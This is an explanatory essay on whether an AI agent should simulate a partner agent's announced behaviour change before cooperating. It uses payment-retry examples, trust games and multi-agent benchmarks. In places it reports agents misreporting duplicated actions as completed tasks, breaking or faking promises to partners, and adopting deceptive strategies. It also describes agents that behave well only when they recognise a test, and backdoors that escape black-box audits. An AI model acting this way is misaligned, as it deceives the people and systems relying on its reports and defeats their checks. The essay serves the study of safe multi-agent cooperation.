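# Whether an AI agent should simulate a partner's proposed behaviour change before cooperating with it

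## What it means to simulate a partner's proposed change

Software agents often work in chains, where each agent's output is the next one's input. An agent here is a program, today usually a large language model (LLM) with some software around it, that repeatedly plans a step, takes it and observes the result. Agents in a chain depend on each other's behaviour, which changes whenever somebody installs a new version of one of them. One way to guard against harmful changes is to simulate the new version to see what it would do before deciding whether to keep cooperating with it.

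Suppose a company pays its suppliers through two agents. The preparer reads invoices and writes payment orders, and its partner sends those orders to the bank. Until now, the partner has reported every failed payment to the preparer, which has decided whether to issue a new order. The partner then announces a new version that will retry failed payments by itself. The preparer can continue as before, continue with limits (for instance, by sending only small orders for a while), or stop.

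An agent's policy is the rule, program or model that determines what it does in each situation. A proposed change is a new policy that the partner has announced but not yet used in the shared work. Forward simulation means running a copy or a model of that new policy through possible situations (a timeout, a duplicate invoice, a closed account) to see what it would do. The simulator, here the preparer, is the agent that runs the simulation and then decides whether to cooperate.

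The word "failed" in the announced change is a problem because, when a request times out, the payment may have gone through and only the reply been lost. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) point out in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that a retry then pays the supplier again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the service recognise a repeat and carry it out only once. Adyen's documentation page *API idempotency* guarantees a single charge when a client resends a timed-out payment this way. But this works only if both attempts carry the same key. Suppose the new partner resends an order under its original key while the preparer, still working to the old arrangement, sees no confirmation and issues a new order with a new key. The bank then has two valid payments, even though each agent followed its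 own rule correctly.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake, using six simulated services, nine recent models and 25,930 test episodes. When an acknowledgement was lost, frontier models told to act exactly once repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they looked up the outcome before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Li also tested a software layer that silently retries failed calls up to three times, which is very close to what the partner announced. It cut the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. A payment partner that uses idempotency keys properly should do better than that, because most of Li's services did not accept them (the billing service did). The preparer could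 not rely on the agent to report duplicates, though, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that had one.

### What can change

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an LLM agent into the model, the harness (the control code that runs the loop and turns the model's outputs into actions) and the scaffold (the tools, memory and services within its reach). A change to any of them, most obviously new model weights, can change the policy. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a way of testing whether a new version of an agent has lost something the old one could do, also covers removing a tool, putting misleading text into a tool's description, and reordering the agent's tools, since position in the list affects which tools some models choose.

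Written instructions matter as much. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared old and new versions of skills on 80 coding tasks. Each new version added a rule naming a specific command, flag, file or identifier. Four agents took the required action more often with the new file, by 23 percentage points on average, although their models and control code stayed the same.

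Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a wave of complaints about the company's coding agent to three even smaller changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, and a limit on answer length in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task). The interface developers use to call the model directly was unaffected, so anyone who tested the model there would have found nothing wrong.

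This matters for the payment partner because its new retry behaviour is probably in a few lines of control code. A preparer could question the partner's exact model for a week and never see a retry.

### What the simulator has to work with

How well an agent can simulate a partner's proposed change depends first on the access the partner gives it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the inner workings), white-box access (everything, including the weights) and "outside-the-box" access (documentation, source code and other facts about how the developers built and deployed the system).

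With the source code and the weights, the preparer can read the retry rule and run the whole agent in any situation it constructs. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies an idealised form of this case, in which simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a fixed amount. The model assumes that the simulator learns exactly what the other player will do, and that the other player cannot react to the simulation. Both assumptions are strong, and much of the later argument depends on what happens when they fail.

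A runnable copy without the source is nearly as useful for this purpose. The preparer can feed it a thousand timeouts and count the retries without knowing why they happen, although it has to supply an imitation bank for the copy to interact with. Query access, where the preparer sends test orders to the new version on the partner's machines, is weaker because the partner controls which version answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered only by a particular input. Seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs helps with rare behaviour, since the evaluator can estimate how likely a response is without waiting for it to appear in a sample.

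Often only a description of the change is available. Under A2A, a widely supported protocol for delegating work between agents, an agent publishes a "card" with its version, skills, addresses and login method. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats everything else as hidden, including the agent's tools, memory, model and plan. The preparer could learn from the card that its partner had moved to a new version, but very little about what was different. It could still write and simulate a small program that behaves as the announcement describes, but any error in the announcement would carry over into the simulation.

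The last resort is a model learned from the partner's past behaviour. The preparer may have logs of thousands of executed orders, and a model trained on them would predict the partner's unchanged behaviour well. But the logs contain no example of the partner retrying a payment, which is the only behaviour the preparer wants to predict.

If one company owns both agents, the preparer can have all of this. When the agents belong to different companies, Reid and colleagues expect that neither side will see enough of the other's agent to simulate it accurately. They suggest instead building a range of plausible counterparties, perhaps other instances of one's own agent, and testing against those. They acknowledge that the results then depend heavily on guesses about how the real counterparty works.

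### Simulation, proof, interface checks and monitoring

Simulation is one of several ways to learn about a changed partner. Another is formal verification, which tries to prove that a property holds in every case, such as that no order ever leads to two charges. In model checking, a common form of formal verification, a program works through all the states that a mathematical model of the system can reach. Abd Alrahman and Piterman (2021), in *Modelling and Verification of Reconfigurable Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a version for agents that adapt their behaviour and rearrange their communication links as they run. The user has to write out each agent's variables, starting conditions and rules for sending and receiving messages. The memory needed for the check grows only polynomially with the length of that description, even though the number of states can grow exponentially. A retry loop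 in the payment partner's control code is short enough to describe this way, but an LLM is not, so a proof would cover the loop but not what the LLM does around it.

A proof can also settle questions that no number of trial runs could, and Li proves a result that applies directly to the payment partner. Two situations both begin with a timeout, but in one the payment request has vanished and in the other it is merely slow. Until the slow payment goes through, every lookup gives the same answer in both. A partner that always gets a vanished payment made must resend it within some time *T*, and it will also resend the slow one because the evidence is the same. If the slow request takes longer than *T* plus the lag before the bank's records show a payment, the supplier gets paid twice. Unless the delay has a known limit, a new version that relies on lookups alone, at a bank that accepts no keys,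 will therefore pay twice whenever the delay is long enough, however good its model is.

An interface check takes much less work, but it tests only whether messages still have the right form. The new partner would very likely pass, since it accepts the same orders and returns the same status codes. But the check misses changes in meaning. "Failed" used to mean that one attempt had failed and the preparer should act; it may now mean that the partner is about to try again. Reid and colleagues warn that this mismatch can occur even when two organisations share a message format, because a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can have different practical consequences on each side without either agent noticing.

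Monitoring means watching the partner after the change. Its great advantage is that the preparer observes the real partner with the real bank. But the preparer finds out about a double payment only after the money has gone, and getting it back from another organisation requires that organisation's cooperation or a formal dispute. Li's agents often reported success after a duplicate, so the preparer should watch the bank statement rather than the partner's reports.

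Before any money moves, forward simulation can show what the partner does after a timeout. If the preparer simulates itself along with the partner, it can also catch the case in which both resend. But a simulation only shows behaviour in the cases it runs. If the new version double-pays one order in 10,000, a run of 1,000 independent simulated orders will show no double payment about 90% of the time. And if the imitation bank always answers within a second, the simulation never includes the kind of slow request that led the frontier models in Li's study to duplicate the action more than half the time. A simulation's fidelity is how closely the simulated behaviour matches what the real partner will do.

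### Accidents and conflicts of interest

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The payment partner could cause either, and the preparer should respond differently to each.

Changes made in good faith often do damage. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a team that replaced a structured instruction in a prompt template with a free-form one. The agent became worse at looking up accounts, the errors spread to later steps, and the team reverted the change within hours. Anthropic tested its length limit for several weeks without seeing any loss of quality, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after running a broader set. Neither intended harm, and a partner like this will share its code if it can, join a test and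 agree on who resends what. Its description of the change may contain mistakes but no lies, and its faults will not be concentrated in the areas the simulation fails to cover.

If the partner's owner earns a fee on every executed payment, extra retries bring in money, so the owner has a reason to announce a careful retry rule and install a careless one. The copy offered for simulation may differ from the one that will run. Random test cases are a decent way to find accidental faults but a poor way to find a fault designed to escape them. The preparer needs evidence that the partner does not control, or terms that make cheating unprofitable.

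The distinction is hard to apply after the fact because a double payment looks the same in both cases. A conflict can also arise without the owner intending any deception. Reid and colleagues note that an LLM agent can arrive at a deceptive bargaining strategy while it runs, even if its owner didn't ask for one and doesn't know about it.

### A small game

Game theory can describe these situations compactly. Suppose a payment has definitely failed, and each agent must choose whether to resend it or wait, without seeing what the other does. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. Let each agent's payoff be 1 for a single payment, 0 for no payment and −3 for a double payment.

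| | Partner resends | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparer resends** | −3 each | 1 each |
| **Preparer waits** | 1 each | 0 each |

A best response is the choice that gives an agent the highest payoff against what the other is doing. The preparer's best response is to wait if the partner resends and to resend if the partner waits. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own alone. This game has two obvious equilibria, in which exactly one agent resends. The preparer resends under the old arrangement, and the announced change would move the agents to the other equilibrium. The two are equally good, but moving between them is risky because one agent may switch when the other has not.

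There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, where each agent chooses among its actions with fixed probabilities. If the partner resends with probability *p*, the preparer averages 1 − 4*p* by resending and *p* by waiting. These are equal at *p* = 1/5, so when both agents resend one time in five, neither can do better by changing alone. Each averages only 0.2, because most of the time nobody resends.

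With these payoffs the partner has no reason to mislead the preparer, so a truthful announcement can replace a simulation. But if the partner earns a fee of 1 for every payment that goes through, including the second half of a double payment, it does better by resending no matter what the preparer does, so the preparer can't rely on a promise to wait.

### Three answers

The preparer can simulate the change first and cooperate only if the result is acceptable. The theoretical case for simulating first starts from a trust game, in which one player must put its money at risk before it knows whether the other will cooperate. A second option is to cooperate without simulating, relying on the partner's record, on contracts or on the partner's own interest in keeping the work. The third option is to adopt the change in stages, for example by testing the new version in a sandbox, where it cannot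 touch real payments, and then shadow running it on live orders without letting it act.

Supporters of these answers can agree on every fact about the payment partner and still disagree about whether a simulation is worth the effort. That depends on the value of information, which is how much better the preparer expects to do by deciding after the simulation than by deciding without it. They also disagree about how closely a simulation will match a partner that belongs to another company and shares little more than a card. A partner with its own interests makes the choice harder, since it may randomise or simulate the preparer in return. Evidence from a simulation or sandbox test is also open to doubt if the partner can tell the test from real payments and behaves better during the test.

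## The case for simulating before cooperation continues

An agent that works well with its partner has usually adapted to the partner's behaviour, so a change in that behaviour can make a useful habit harmful. For example, the preparer's habit of reissuing unconfirmed orders can start to cause double payments. Simulating the new version first can catch such accidents. If the partner could gain by cheating, the prospect of a simulation may also discourage it from installing a harmful version.

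### Learning to work with yesterday's partner

*Efficient Multi-Agent Cooperation Learning through Teammate Lookahead* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the accidental version of this problem in teams of agents that learn together by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In each round, every agent uses its experience with its current teammates to improve its own policy. Because the teammates are also changing, each agent ends the round adapted to policies its teammates no longer use. Chen and colleagues call this teammate delay. In their example, a cook starts out making hamburgers, and a purchaser learns to buy the ingredients for them. In the same round, the cook switches to vegetable salad. The purchaser then brings the wrong ingredients, although each change made sense given what the other agent had been doing.

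The paper also proves a limit on how misleading the old experience can be. An agent learns by maximising an estimate of the team's future reward, and the estimate assumes particular policies for everyone in the team. The gap between this estimate and what the *n* updated agents really earn is at most

4*εγ*(*α*₁ + … + *α*ₙ) / (1 − *γ*)².

Here *α*ᵢ measures how far agent *i*'s updated policy is from the policy assumed during learning, in the situation where the two differ most. The discount factor *γ*, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count, and *ε* is the most that a single choice of actions can gain or lose compared with the team's current policy. If the agents learn with the teammates they will actually have, every *α* is zero and the gap disappears. The formula is a poor guide to the size of typical losses (with *γ* at 0.99, it multiplies *ε* and the *α*s by nearly 40,000),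 but it does show that the assumption about the partner is what needs correcting.

Chen and colleagues correct it by simulation. The agents first fit a model of their environment to recorded experience. Inside the model, they play their current policies and do one practice round of learning to forecast everyone's next policy. They then collect real experience using the forecast policies and make the real update from that experience. The forecast is approximate because the real update depends on it, and the method makes a single pass instead of repeating until the two agree. Even so, in the four robot tasks where they measured it, the forecast was closer to the agents' actual next policies than the current policies were.

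To test this, they compared HAPPO, a leading method in which agents update one after another, with and without lookahead on 12 tasks. Lookahead did better on nine. The largest gain came on a simulated four-legged robot whose eight joints are divided between two agents, where the average score rose 37%, from 2,471 to 3,393. In a football exercise that starts from a corner kick, the success rate rose from 49% to 63%. Gains in battles from the video game StarCraft were only 2 to 3.5 percentage points. On a two-legged walking robot, lookahead lowered the score by 20% with one division of the joints and by 4% with another. Chen and colleagues suspect that the environment model failed to capture how the robot keeps its balance, which would mean that acting on a poor simulation was worse than not looking ahead.

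These agents can compute one another's next update because they all learn by the same method, whereas the preparer has no way to derive its partner's retry rule. However, the new payment version already exists, so if the partner shares a copy, the preparer can run it instead of forecasting its behaviour.

### When agents are told about a change

Agents built on language models could simply tell each other what they are changing, which would take much less computation than a simulation. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each add a different feature to their own copy of the same code. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's edits. At the end, a program merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The two features are always compatible,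 but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions conflict, so the agents have to coordinate.

For comparison, Khatua and colleagues also had one agent build both features alone. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
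| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Messages made no significant difference to success, although the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. The messages helped agents agree on who would edit which lines, but rarely on what the merged code should do.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures to find out why they happened. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other acted as if that were not happening. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner could not check. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

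One of their examples closely resembles the payment case. An agent told its partner that it had renamed a function from "edit_file" to "edit_files" and that the function now handled several files at once. The partner replied that it would keep using "edit_file", the name it saw in its own copy. After the merge, a list of files reached code that expected a single file name, and the program failed. The announcement was accurate, but the partner didn't work out what it meant for its own code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes a more blatant case, in which one agent warned that an edit would create a conflict and the other answered that it would make that edit.

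Announcements can also be wrong. In another failed task, an agent reported that it had added two parameters to a function when the merged code contained only one. The partner could not have known this from the messages. If it had run the other agent's code, it would have found out at once, and it would probably have caught the problem with the renamed function too. Khatua and colleagues similarly recommend that agents check that their changes work together before declaring them safe.

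A later version of the study makes it harder to blame these failures on the division of labour itself. Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers working under the same constraints solved nine tasks out of ten, while agents solved three. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

But none of these agents simulated its partner, so the study shows a need that simulation might meet but doesn't test whether it would. More recent results suggest that better organisation may solve much of the problem without simulation, at least when one owner can set up both agents as a team. In May 2026, the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reported a success rate of 51% for two agents sharing a version-control system, against 56% for a single agent. A team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad reached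 61%. A preparer and a payment partner from different companies would have a harder time agreeing on who leads.

### Simulating the partner before every move

The coding agents often had the information they needed but failed to work out what followed from it. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, built an agent called DTPAgent that works this out before every move. They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must prepare dishes without getting in each other's way. DTPAgent controls one cook and knows nothing in advance about the other cook's policy.

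DTPAgent uses a small language model, with seven billion parameters, to predict the partner's next action from examples of the partner's past actions. It uses the same model to predict how the kitchen will change and what reward the team will get. For each action it could take now, DTPAgent simulates ten possible continuations to the end of the game, choosing its own later actions at random and using the model to predict the partner's. It scores each action by its best continuation and takes the action with the highest score. After each real move, it adds what happened to its examples, so its predictions can adapt without retraining when the partner's behaviour changes.

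With unfamiliar partners, DTPAgent generally scored higher than agents trained specifically for Overcooked and other agents built on the same language model. This is encouraging because its predictions of the partner's next action were right only 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the kitchen. When Jing and colleagues replaced those predictions with random guesses, which were right about 17% of the time, the team's score dropped significantly. Running more simulations per action, up to 20, also tended to raise the score, although each one adds to an amount of computation that Jing and colleagues acknowledge is already high.

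After a wrong prediction in Overcooked, DTPAgent can plan again at the next move, but the preparer may have no way to undo a double payment. DTPAgent also learns about its partner by watching it, so it could not predict a new retry rule until it had seen a retry. It scores each action by its best continuation. This is reasonable for its own later moves, which it chooses, but it can also give a high score to an action that works only if the partner happens to respond well. To avoid rare double payments, the preparer should give more weight to the worst continuations.

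### A partner that would gain by cheating

The agents in these experiments share a goal, so simulation helps them only by preventing mistakes. Kovařík and colleagues consider a partner that would profit from cheating. In that case, simulation can also influence which policy the partner installs.

In their trust game, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble could instruct the assistant to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. If Alice walks out instead, neither side gains anything. The preparer is in much the same position when it has to hand over orders without knowing which retry rule its partner has installed.

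Suppose first that Alice cannot simulate Bobble. If there is any chance that she will trust Bobble, Bobble does better by betraying her, because betraying her trust earns $150,000 and cooperating earns $25,000. If Bobble betrays her with probability *q*, her expected payoff from trusting, in thousands of dollars, is 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 25 − 125*q*, which is negative when *q* is above 1/5. She therefore walks out in every equilibrium, and both of them get nothing, even though cooperation would have given each $25,000.

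Suppose that Bobble shares enough source code for Alice to simulate the assistant for $7,000. If she finds that it will cooperate, she trusts it and gains $25,000 − $7,000 = $18,000. If she finds that it will betray her, she walks out and loses only the $7,000. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
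| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate, then decide** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. She would then be giving up 7 to learn something she already knew, and would do better to trust blindly. But if she always trusted blindly, Bobble would betray her. So in the equilibrium where they cooperate, each must mix its actions in proportions that leave the other with no reason to change.

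Simulating is worth 25(1 − *q*) − 7 = 18 − 25*q* to Alice. For her to be willing to mix, this has to equal the value of blind trust:

18 − 25*q* = 25 − 125*q*, so *q* = 7/100.

Bobble betrays her 7% of the time. Her expected gain is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, which is better than walking out.

Bobble's indifference determines how often Alice simulates. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether or not she simulates. Betraying earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she simulates with probability *s*, the two are equal when

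25 = 150(1 − *s*), so *s* = 5/6.

Alice therefore simulates five times out of six and trusts Bobble without simulating the rest of the time. On average, this leaves Alice $16,250 and Bobble $25,000 better off than if she had walked out.

Of a possible 25, Alice loses an average of 5.83 to simulations. She loses another 1.75 because no cooperation takes place in the 7% of cases where Bobble chooses betrayal. Successful betrayals, which happen only when Bobble chooses to betray and Alice has not simulated, occur about 1.2% of the time and account for an average loss of 1.17. Most of her loss therefore comes from simulations, the great majority of which find nothing wrong.

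Alice's ability to simulate does not guarantee this outcome, because there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble betrays so often that she walks out without simulating. With these payoffs, that happens if Bobble betrays at least 72% of the time, because cooperation would then be too rare to make simulating worthwhile. Alice and Bobble need some reason to expect the better equilibrium, such as a history of successful cooperation.

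### Why cheaper simulation does not lead to more of it

In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice does not simulate more often as simulation gets cheaper. If a simulation costs *c* thousand dollars, the same calculation gives a betrayal rate of *c*/100 and an expected gain for Alice of 25 − 1.25*c*. The equilibrium exists as long as *c* is at most 20.

| Cost of simulation | Partner betrays | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Partner's gain |
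|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 14 | 14% | 5/6 | 7.5 | 25 |

The rate of simulation stays the same when its cost changes because, in equilibrium, the rate must make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and betraying. It therefore depends only on Bobble's payoffs, and Bobble does not bear that cost. If a fine reduced Bobble's gain from a successful betrayal from 150 to 50, Alice would need to simulate only half the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that a small change in the cost of simulation does not change the simulator's strategy and changes the partner's strategy linearly, except at a limited number of costs where the type of equilibrium changes.

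Cheaper simulation does reduce betrayal. But some betrayal remains as long as simulating costs anything, because otherwise Alice would have no reason to pay for it. A simulation costs her 7 and saves her 100 whenever Bobble was going to betray her, so it breaks even at a betrayal rate of 7%. If Bobble betrayed her less often than that, she would stop simulating, and Bobble would again profit from betrayal.

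Accidents work differently, because the chance of a software bug does not depend on how often anyone checks for it. Suppose Bobble is honest, but there is a fixed probability that a fault in the assistant will cost Alice the same $100,000. If simulation costs $7,000, she should trust blindly when that probability is below 7%, simulate every time when it is between 7% and 72%, and walk out when it is higher. A lower simulation cost widens the range in which she should simulate. A preparer that thinks its partner is merely careless should therefore simulate more as simulation gets cheaper. One that faces a calculating partner can expect to simulate as often as before and find fewer problems.

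The last column of the table also shows that Bobble gains a lot by sharing enough code to bring the cost of simulation below 20, since Alice would otherwise walk out. Any further reduction would benefit Alice but not Bobble.

### When cheap simulation helps both sides

Kovařík and colleagues extend the argument to generalised trust games, in which a lack of trust in the partner is the only obstacle to cooperation. Their definition uses a modified game in which the partner openly commits to a single action, knowing that the simulator will see the commitment and respond in the way that is best for itself. The original game is a generalised trust game if every outcome that can result is strictly better for both players than every equilibrium of the original. Alice and Bobble's game qualifies because Bobble would commit to cooperating and Alice would trust it, giving each of them 25 instead of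 nothing.

Their theorem states that if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, every generalised trust game has an equilibrium in which the simulator at least sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium without simulation. The theorem also requires that whenever several responses are equally good for the simulator, they are equally good for the partner.

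The proof usually builds the same kind of equilibrium as in Alice's case. The partner mostly plays the action it would have committed to, and occasionally plays a tempting alternative. The simulator sometimes simulates and otherwise plays the best response to the promised action. The probability of the tempting alternative is proportional to the payoff deducted for simulating, so as that deduction approaches zero, both players' payoffs approach what they would get if the partner could commit openly. When the deduction is small, simulation can therefore replace a binding promise that the partner has no other way to make. The theorem does not cover games with other obstacles to cooperation, and simulation leaves both players worse off in some of those games.

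The result also depends on the simulation being perfect (revealing even how the partner's random choices will turn out), one-sided and unnoticed. Alice can tolerate some imperfection, though. If she simulated every time but missed a fraction *m* of betrayals, betraying would earn Bobble 150*m*, so Bobble would still prefer to cooperate if she missed fewer than one in six. She also needs access to the program that will run, and Kovařík and colleagues point out that a partner may be unwilling to share it, to protect trade secrets.

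One-sidedness means Alice can simulate Bobble's assistant, but Bobble cannot simulate her. If Bobble could, it might predict when she would trust blindly and betray her only then.

The argument fails if the assistant can react to being simulated. An assistant that recognised the simulation could cooperate during it and then take the $150,000, so Alice would lose her savings and the $7,000 she spent on checking. Her best choice would be to walk out, as it was before she could simulate the assistant.

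## The case for cooperating without simulating

Being able to simulate helped both sides in the trust game, but in other games it leaves one or both worse off. Agents also have ways to keep a partner cooperative without predicting its behaviour, such as judging it by results or leaving when it cheats. If these work well enough, the preparer can keep sending orders through its partner without running the new version first.

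### How the power to simulate can do harm

Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which being readable destroys a partnership. One founder invites another to start a business. If the second founder accepts, the business succeeds and each gains 100. The second founder then puts the profits in an account with a four-letter password, which the first founder can try to guess. If the guess is correct, the first founder takes everything and ends up with 200, while the second ends up with −10. If it is wrong, the first founder goes to jail, with a payoff of −999.

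There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the first founder has almost no chance of guessing the right one, and the two founders work together honestly. But if the first founder can simulate the second, including the choice of password, for less than 100, simulating and stealing pays better than honesty. The second founder expects this and turns down the offer, so both get nothing. A promise not to simulate would not help, because the first founder would profit from breaking it once the money was in the account.

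The payment partner has secrets of this kind, such as its bank credentials and fraud detection rules. It can replace the credentials with dummies before sharing a copy, and the retry rule will behave as before. The fraud rules are harder to remove because they affect which payments go through.

Simulation can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. In the following game, the simulator's payoff comes first.

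| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the partner plays left because that is better for it whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays down and gets 2. If the simulator can simulate the partner before moving, the partner can play right, knowing that the simulator will see this and play up to get 1 instead of 0. The partner's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and the simulator's falls from 2 to 1. The old equilibrium still exists, but it is fragile, since any small chance that the partner will play right gives the simulator a reason to simulate.

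The problem remains even if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff. With a reduction of 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, while the partner plays right 90% of the time. The simulator's average payoff is then 0.9. A payment partner could take advantage of a preparer known to read new versions by dropping a chore, such as matching payments to invoices. The preparer would notice and take over the chore. If the partner expected nobody to look, it might keep doing the chore to avoid a mess that hurt both sides.

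When one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, the partner picks a number from 1 to *N* and the simulator tries to guess it. The partner pays the simulator 1 for a right guess and receives 1 for a wrong one. With ten numbers, the simulator loses an average of 0.8 per round without simulation, but would win 1 every round if it could simulate for free. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game, at any cost of simulation, the simulator does at least as well in equilibrium as it would without simulation, and the partner does no better. Most partnerships create some joint value, but usually part of the interaction is still zero-sum. For instance, a preparer that could run its partner's negotiating code could find the lowest fee the partner would accept.

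In some games, both sides do best when simulation is expensive, but not too expensive. In one, Alice can walk out or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he chooses between a joint project worth 100 to each and a guessing game with stakes of 150 that Alice will almost certainly lose. The project has the same weakness as the startup, because Alice could take 200 if she knew Bob's password.

| Simulation | What happens | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
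|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Alice walks out, because Bob would choose the guessing game | 0 | 0 |
| Free | Bob walks out, because Alice would beat him or rob him | 0 | 0 |
| Costs 101 | Bob nearly always chooses the project and Alice usually trusts him | nearly 100 | about 75 |

If simulating costs 101, Alice would not do it just to rob Bob, since stealing brings her only 100 more than honest work. But simulating would turn a loss of 150 in the guessing game into a win of 150, and this threat discourages Bob from choosing that game. In equilibrium, she simulates about a quarter of the time. She usually finds that Bob has chosen the project and, having already paid for the simulation, robs him. Bob still does much better than if he had walked out. A partner with something to steal may therefore want access to its code to be slow or expensive, unlike the partner in the trust game, who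 had nothing to lose from making access cheap.

### Knowing whether simulation will help

The preparer could avoid these harms if it knew which game it was playing. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for two-player games in general, it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one. So any method that always gives the right answer will almost certainly take impractically long on some large games. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) reaches a similar result for simulators that learn the probabilities of a partner's actions but not which action the partner will take.

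These results concern the worst case. If simulation takes few resources and the payoffs contain no coincidences such as exact ties, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. However, each column of the table stands for a complete policy, and a partner with 30 independent on-off settings has more than a billion possible policies. The preparer would also need to know how much each outcome is worth to its partner, including any hidden fees, so filling in the table could easily be harder than solving the game.

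Some experimental evidence also suggests that openness can reduce cooperation. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five language-model agents could pay into a shared pool that benefited everyone. One agent, the leader, could fine the others, and the others could offer the leader payments. In some games, all the agents could see past contributions, fines and offers to the leader. This disclosure had mixed effects on contributions, but it significantly reduced the group's earnings when one agent contributed nothing and kept offering the leader a small bribe. Baltaji and Varshney also cite an experiment by Giudice and colleagues in which cooperation suffered when agents learned which models their peers were running on. Neither experiment gave agents a simulation of a partner's future behaviour, so both are only indirect evidence about whether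 to simulate a partner's proposed change before cooperating.

### Relying on future business

A partner that wants to keep a customer may behave well even if nobody checks. Suppose Alice and Bobble play the trust game repeatedly, with the same sums at stake each time, and Alice will never return after a betrayal. If there is a probability *δ* of another round after each one, cooperating earns Bobble an expected total of 25/(1 − *δ*) thousand dollars. Betraying Alice earns 150 once. Bobble therefore prefers to cooperate if

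25/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 150, or *δ* ≥ 5/6.

This fraction equals the rate at which Alice had to simulate in the one-off game, because a lost customer and a failed betrayal deter Bobble in the same way. Here, though, Alice pays nothing for simulations and earns 25 per round, compared with 16.25 in the equilibrium where she sometimes simulated. But she must be able to recognise a betrayal, and her threat to leave won't work if Bobble already plans to close the business.

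### Judging a partner by results

An agent often can't see what its partner is doing. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, designed an agent that decides whether to cooperate by looking only at its own rewards. The agent first practises the game to learn a cooperative policy and a selfish one. It also estimates *ρ*(CC), its average reward when both sides cooperate, and *ρ*(CD), its average reward when it cooperates with a selfish partner. It then cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above

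*T* = (1 − *α*)*ρ*(CC) + *αρ*(CD),

and otherwise plays selfishly. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a partner that always cooperates will receive full cooperation in the long run. A partner that keeps the agent's average below *T* will end up earning no more than if both had been selfish from the start.

The agent played a test game in which two players fish from opposite sides of a lake, out of each other's sight. A young fish is worth 1, but if a player leaves it alone, it swims across and becomes worth 3 to the other player. The agent kept cooperating with partners that left the young fish alone, and quickly stopped selfish partners from taking full advantage of it.

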